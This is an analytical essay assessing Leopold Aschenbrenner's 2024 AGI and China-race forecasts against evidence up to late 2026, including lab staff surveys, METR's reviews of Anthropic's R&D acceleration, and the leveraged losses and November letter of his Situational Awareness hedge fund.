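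All of this matters more for Anthropic's safety case than for understanding what lab staff expect, for which their first answers may be the best evidence. Nearly a third of a small group of lab employees initially thought the model had at least a 50% chance of being able to do a junior colleague's job within months. If this group is representative, lab staff in early 2026 disagreed about whether AGI was near, even when the bar was only entry-level work.

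The newer evidence is mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic ran another staff survey for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, responded to a claimed fourfold gain in employees' productivity with a sceptical post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The full title goes on to say that the writer would then "radically shorten my timelines", implying that the figure was hard to believe. In September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the model remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Individual employees may disagree with this official judgement.

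### A few hundred people out of how many?

If Aschenbrenner's "few hundred" means 300 people, all working at the leading labs, and those labs had 3,000 technical staff between them in mid-2024, his group would be 10 per cent of the total. The share would be 15 per cent with 2,000 staff and 6 per cent with 5,000. These staff totals are assumptions chosen to show the scale. OpenAI alone had about 770 employees in November 2023. At each total, the true share would be lower, because Aschenbrenner places some of the few hundred outside the labs.

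If only one lab researcher in ten had understood what was coming, the chance that seven picked at random would all be discussing self-improving AI at work, as the seven interviewed were, would be one in ten million. The seven were not picked at random, many more people may have caught on by 2025, and discussing an idea takes less than having "situational awareness". Still, the contrast suggests that Aschenbrenner's number fits only a demanding definition of the term, such as sharing most of his conclusions. His view was a minority one inside the labs by that definition, but his number was probably much too small if the term only means taking the possibility of AGI this decade seriously.

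### China before and after June 2024

Surveys provide little evidence about expectations of a race with China, so the main evidence is what the heads of the labs said. In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI called for "new institutions for governance" and did not mention China. A month earlier, Sam Altman told a conference in Beijing by video that making advanced AI safe would need the best minds from around the world, including China's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was already closer to Aschenbrenner's position. He told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that the United States should secure its supply of AI chips to keep its lead.

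Lab leaders took a harder tone after the essays. In July 2024, Altman wrote in The Washington Post that the world had to choose between AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian states. That October, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use a lead in AI to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports "to widen the U.S. AI lead", including restrictions on a specific chip sold to China. It also urged security clearances for people in the industry and classified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies. Anthropic wanted officials to test the labs' models and help guard them, but it did not ask the government to take over the work.

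Insiders may have been admitting what they had long believed, or Aschenbrenner may have changed their minds, but the timing also fits explanations unrelated to him. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that Anthropic discusses in its submission. A new administration had also taken office and asked for advice on maintaining American "dominance" in AI. A company that wants something from such a government will talk about China whatever it privately thinks. To tell these explanations apart, we would need private statements from the same people before June 2024. Amodei's testimony is public, so it is only a hint that at least one leader had not needed persuading.

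A Chinese professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed said of Chinese AI companies that "they just want to use AI to make some money". This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the supposed rivals of American labs had not yet joined the race to superintelligence that some American insiders expected.

### Private documents

Courts can make companies hand over emails and diaries, but the best-known documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman are too old to show when staff in 2024 expected AGI to arrive, or whether they expected governments to compete for it. The case went to trial in 2026, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk to ask whether the start-up incubator Altman then ran should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The phrase sounds like Aschenbrenner, but Altman meant a private laboratory, and the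 rival he wanted to beat was Google. The diary entries of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, date from 2017 and concern money and control of the company. Documents from this period can show that the founders took AGI seriously and thought in terms of a race.

Anthropic's public report on the risks of its models, published in August 2026, can be compared with a private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had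 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

So the company was somewhat less sure in private that progress was still below the line. The difference is one of emphasis, and nobody was hiding a date for AGI. This is also a single example, from two years after the essays, and it concerns the speed of research. But one would expect such a gap from a cautious legal department, and it gives little support to the idea that labs privately hold a very different view of the future.

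### What staff are free to say

Employees have reasons to keep quiet that are unrelated to their beliefs. When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. 80,000 Hours says that he risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing. He kept the equity in the end. That June, he and others signed a public letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI risks without fear of reprisal. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. They had just seen the company dismiss Aschenbrenner, though accounts of the dismissal differ.

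Insiders' silence is not evidence of a secret consensus for or against Aschenbrenner. A non-disparagement agreement can discourage a former employee from voicing alarm, but also from saying that the company exaggerates and that AGI is decades away. Employees who own shares also gain when investors believe AGI is near.

The interviews by Field and colleagues were anonymous, which is one reason to give them more weight than their small sample would suggest. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees did not offer the same protection, since the company knew whom to contact about their answers. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure.

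Redwood Research proposed that a third party survey or interview employees, managers and leaders instead, and publish what they say. METR came close to doing so between August and October 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, read the company's employee surveys and interviewed about 15 staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The evaluators add that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about it.

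## How the forecasts and Aschenbrenner's investments have fared

Aschenbrenner asked readers to trust a few hundred people because of their earlier predictions, but he did not list those predictions, so nobody can check them. His own forecasts from June 2024 are on record, and the dates for several of them had passed by early December 2026.

### Objections from August 2024

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, written for the law and national security site Lawfare two months after the essays came out, Kannegieter (2024) listed the "leaps of faith" he thought AGI by 2027 depended on. He worried that officials who believed in a three-year deadline could justify almost anything to meet it.

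His central claim was that language models cannot reason. He argued that they match patterns in their training data and fail on new problems. He cited models that had learned "A is B" but could not work out that B is A, and noted that GPT-4 got no more than 10 per cent of sums right once the numbers had five digits. He also cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles designed so that memorised text does not help. In July 2024 the best model scored 43 per cent on it, while people averaged 84 per cent.

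This objection has held up worst. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent on ARC puzzles, and 88 per cent with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, one of the three "unhobbling" changes Aschenbrenner had wanted. Kannegieter had expected little from such methods, arguing that a model without common sense would also choose the wrong intermediate steps. By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, whose solutions could not have been in their training data, and computers had checked each step of the proofs.

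Kannegieter did better on data, though not on the part he stressed, a shortage of text. He warned that good public text could run out around 2028 and that copyright suits might cut off some of it sooner. Labs have eased the shortage by letting models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, much as the Go program AlphaGo learned from games it won or lost. But Kannegieter also pointed out that most tasks have no such clear result and that experts have never written down much of what they know, and those points have held up. Models have advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, and in September 2026 Anthropic still judged its best model well below its own researchers, who have to decide which questions are worth asking.

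He was right to object to grading models by school year for the same reason. He wrote that a typical teenager cannot write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. A system that can prove a famous theorem but still falls short as a research colleague does not fit on a scale from preschooler to PhD.

He also complained that Aschenbrenner used the word "hallucination", meaning a model's confident fabrication, only once in 165 pages. He argued that an automated researcher that builds on its own fabrications would soon be useless. The arithmetic supports him, since a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred steps without error only 37 per cent of the time. But programmers have tests that catch many of the errors, and the labs have handed models much of their coding despite the unreliability.

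Kannegieter also quoted Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that the company's unreleased models were "not that far ahead" of the public ones. If she was right, insiders in mid-2024 had seen roughly the same models as everyone else, and their confidence came from drawing a different conclusion about them.

### The forecasts so far

| Forecast of June 2024 | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
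|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | Right for many tasks, doubtful for whole jobs |
| Models reach PhD or expert level at solving problems | End of 2027 | Already true in mathematics |
| A big technology company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Late, probably by about six months |
| AGI | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Key AGI secrets leak to China | Mid-2026 | Impossible to settle from public evidence |
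| Open models fade | No firm date | Wrong |
| The US government runs an AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Not begun, not yet due |

Whether AI now outpaces college graduates depends on what "outpace" means. Given a clear brief, a leading model does many office tasks as well as a good graduate and much faster, but holding down a job is harder. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed its model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

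Revenue is easier to measure. Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, up about 47 per cent on the previous quarter, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That implies about $11.6 billion for April to June, or $46 billion a year, roughly half of the $100 billion Aschenbrenner forecast for the middle of 2026. By October Anthropic's annual rate had reached $81 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026). At 47 per cent growth a quarter, it would pass $100 billion around the end of the year. Aschenbrenner had companies like Google and Microsoft in mind, whose AI income is hard to separate from the rest, but this is a small miss for a forecast that extended a young and very steep curve by two years.

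He also forecast the physical build-out well. He had argued that only natural gas could power the largest clusters, despite the big cloud companies' climate pledges. Dubach notes that Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a planned 7.5-gigawatt site, and that more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity were in development in the United States by May 2026.

The Free Press (2026) wrote that Aschenbrenner had predicted an AI revolution much sooner than most people anticipated and "turned out to be right". He has been right so far about the speed of progress, but it is too early to judge his most important forecast, AGI by 2027, which has another year to run.

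### Secrets, open models and the government

His most alarming forecast with a deadline was about espionage. In a passage that Axios quoted, he wrote that China's ruling party would obtain "key AGI breakthroughs" from American labs within one to two years. The two years ended in June 2026. A lack of public reports proves little, because a competent thief would hide the theft and the victim might never notice it. Good Chinese models are also weak evidence of theft, because developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, without stealing any code.

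Aschenbrenner was wrong about open models, which anyone can download and run. He expected them to fade as the labs kept their best methods secret. Instead, the best open models, mostly Chinese, trail the leading American models by some months. The very best models are still proprietary. But he wanted to guard the labs like weapons sites to keep the technology from rivals, and that won't delay rivals much if they can download something nearly as good for free within a year.

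The consequences for the race with China that he describes are less clear. A gap of several months is uncomfortably close to the two-month lead that he thought too short for a safety pause. But if Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, they can follow the leader closely but not overtake it. That would weaken his case for hurrying, although a follower could still do serious damage with what it copied.

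No government has taken over the labs, so Aschenbrenner's forecast of The Project has not come true so far. Aaronson told Fortune that when he first read the essays, he imagined "some general or national security person" deciding that they required action. Dubach found that the Trump administration has been more interested in selling AI than in running it. But Aschenbrenner can fairly say that he predicted a sudden change, like the one in March 2020, with little of it visible a year in advance. His forecast is therefore hard to fault before the end of 2028.

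Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have clearly done better than his political ones, even allowing for the political ones that are not yet due. He could extend years of measurements to forecast compute and algorithms, but relied on historical analogies for Washington and Beijing. People close to the labs recognised the ideas in the technical chapters as ones they already commonly discussed, while The Project surprised his own friends. Other insiders are therefore most likely to have shared the forecasts that have held up best.

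### The fund

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, began in 2024 with about $225 million, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its backers included the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The fund mostly bought shares in companies that supply the AI boom, such as data-centre operators and makers of memory chips, and it bet against software companies that Aschenbrenner expected AI to ruin.

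The fund returned 439 per cent in the first half of 2026, and its assets reportedly peaked at $45 billion. The return alone doesn't explain that peak. 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, says the fund started the year with a little over $4 billion in net assets, which a 439 per cent gain would turn into about $22 billion. Either the rest was new money, or the $45 billion is a measure of something other than net assets.

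Then, in late July, AI shares fell sharply. The fund had borrowed against its holdings, so its banks demanded more collateral. It sold shares to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders who had worked out what it owned bet that it would have to sell more. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that Citadel, the hedge fund run by Ken Griffin, bought most of the public portfolio at over 10 per cent below market value. About $10 billion was left. "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us," Aschenbrenner told investors in a letter quoted by Sen and Saini (2026).

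The fund lost 67 per cent in July but was still up 80 per cent for the year because of its earlier gains. An investment of $100 in January had grown to $539 by the end of June, then fell to about $180 by the end of July. Anyone who invested at the start of July lost two-thirds of their money that month. Aschenbrenner had been asking investors for new capital only days before the collapse, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

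Accounts of how much he had borrowed differ. Roytburg, citing The Wall Street Journal, says he borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. 晓静, working from Aschenbrenner's later letter, says that for each dollar of capital the fund owned about $1.60 of shares and had bet about $1 on other shares falling. The second account fits the result better. If the fund had borrowed three dollars for each dollar of capital, it would have owned four dollars of shares, and a 30 per cent fall would have cost it $1.20, more than all its capital. With $1.60 of shares, the same fall would have cost 48 cents. The fund also lost money on its bets against software and outsourcing companies, whose shares rose by 30 to 50 per cent. He had also bet against the memory maker Micron to offset his holdings in its competitors SK Hynix and Kioxia, but Micron fell much less than they did.

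### Being right and losing money

Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much to stake on a favourable bet to make money grow as fast as possible in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning, the formula gives a stake of 20 per cent of one's capital. Someone who mistakenly puts the chance at 90 per cent would stake 80 per cent and, over a long run of such bets, lose an average of about a quarter of their money per round, even though the odds favour each bet.

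The example shows why the July loss is weak evidence about the AI forecast. The Decoder and Stanciuc both conclude that borrowing ruined the trade and that the demand for chips, memory and power was real. Elon Musk made much the same point in November, 凤凰网 reports, saying that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence but that timing matters enormously when an exponential curve is also volatile. The loss still has some bearing on the forecast, because investors sold when they doubted that the spending on AI would pay for itself, and Aschenbrenner was partly forecasting that AI would earn money.

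His gains do not confirm his forecast of AGI either. SK Hynix shares rose about sixteenfold from the price he first paid because data centres needed more memory than manufacturers could make. An investor who expected only a long boom in chatbots and coding tools could have bought the shares for the same reason.

Aschenbrenner's fund kept its stake in Anthropic through the July sale, but not entirely by choice. Roytburg reports that during the crisis Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of it to two venture capital firms, but the deal fell through. Keeping the stake is therefore weaker evidence of his conviction than it later seemed. The attempt to sell doesn't show that he had lost conviction either, because he needed cash.

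### The letter of November 2026

Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors again on 24 November 2026. The letter is 167 pages long, slightly longer than the original essays. Dina (2026) reports in *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* that he now expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. Before then, he expects Claude, Anthropic's AI, to fully automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95 per cent by that November, and he expects AI researchers better than any human by the end of 2027.

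These dates are at the early end of what he wrote in 2024, when he gave both a faster and a slower schedule. He has not postponed them in the two and a half years since. According to 凤凰网, he concedes that he assumed the curve behind the automation dates rather than fitting it to data.

The reasoning still starts from a normal year in which computing power and algorithms each add half an OOM. Aschenbrenner estimates that AI assistance already makes algorithms improve two to three times as fast as before. At that rate, algorithms add 1 to 1.5 OOMs a year, which brings the total to 1.5 to 2 OOMs instead of 1, so AI as a whole advances 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it used to.

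He expects 2027 to bring the equivalent of two to six normal years of progress, with a median of about three. If computing power keeps adding half an OOM a year, three years' progress requires 2.5 OOMs from algorithms, which is five times the old pace, and six years' progress requires eleven times the old pace. The tenfold speed-up he supposed in 2024 is now close to the top of his range for 2027.

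As evidence, he writes in the letter, according to 晓静, that AI agents at Anthropic now work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and that engineers there deliver more than 45 times as much code per person as in 2024. METR drew on internal data for its autumn study of Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to AI's help with research.

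The letter also contains the best reason for doubt. Aschenbrenner admits that researchers may write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips and some of the work needs human judgement. His figures quantify the objection about scarce computing power that James Bradbury raised in 2024. Aschenbrenner thinks such limits will slow the acceleration without stopping it. But to reach five times the old pace within a year, the labs would have to learn much more from each experiment or find far more chips.

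Aschenbrenner expects OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, about seven times its level this autumn. If both companies grew by 47 per cent a quarter until then, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, their revenue would rise roughly sixfold, a little short of his forecast. But Anthropic's growth is slowing quickly, down from about 144 per cent in the second quarter. In one of his scenarios for reaching $1 trillion, 50,000 people each spend $20 million a year on Claude. His entire fund was spending at an annual rate of about $18 million in November.

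Aschenbrenner has become more careful with money, though not with the dates in his forecasts. His fund has stopped borrowing and betting against shares, and he is looking for a chief risk officer. He now sensibly allows for being wrong when he invests. According to Dina, he wrote, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." He reported a loss of 65 per cent for the quarter and a gain of 88.5 per cent for the year to September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) points out that these figures leave out a further fall in AI shares in October.

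Aschenbrenner's investments make it hard to doubt that he believes what he writes, but they don't show whether his former colleagues believe it. His backers, some of whom know the labs well, may simply have expected a boom and thought a gifted young man could profit from it. He hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Roytburg, and he tells investors that some people inside Anthropic already use Claude as heavily as his $20 million customers would. As in 2024, readers have only his word for what such people do and think. By late 2025, at least one former colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his forecast for AGI to a later date, while Aschenbrenner had kept his.
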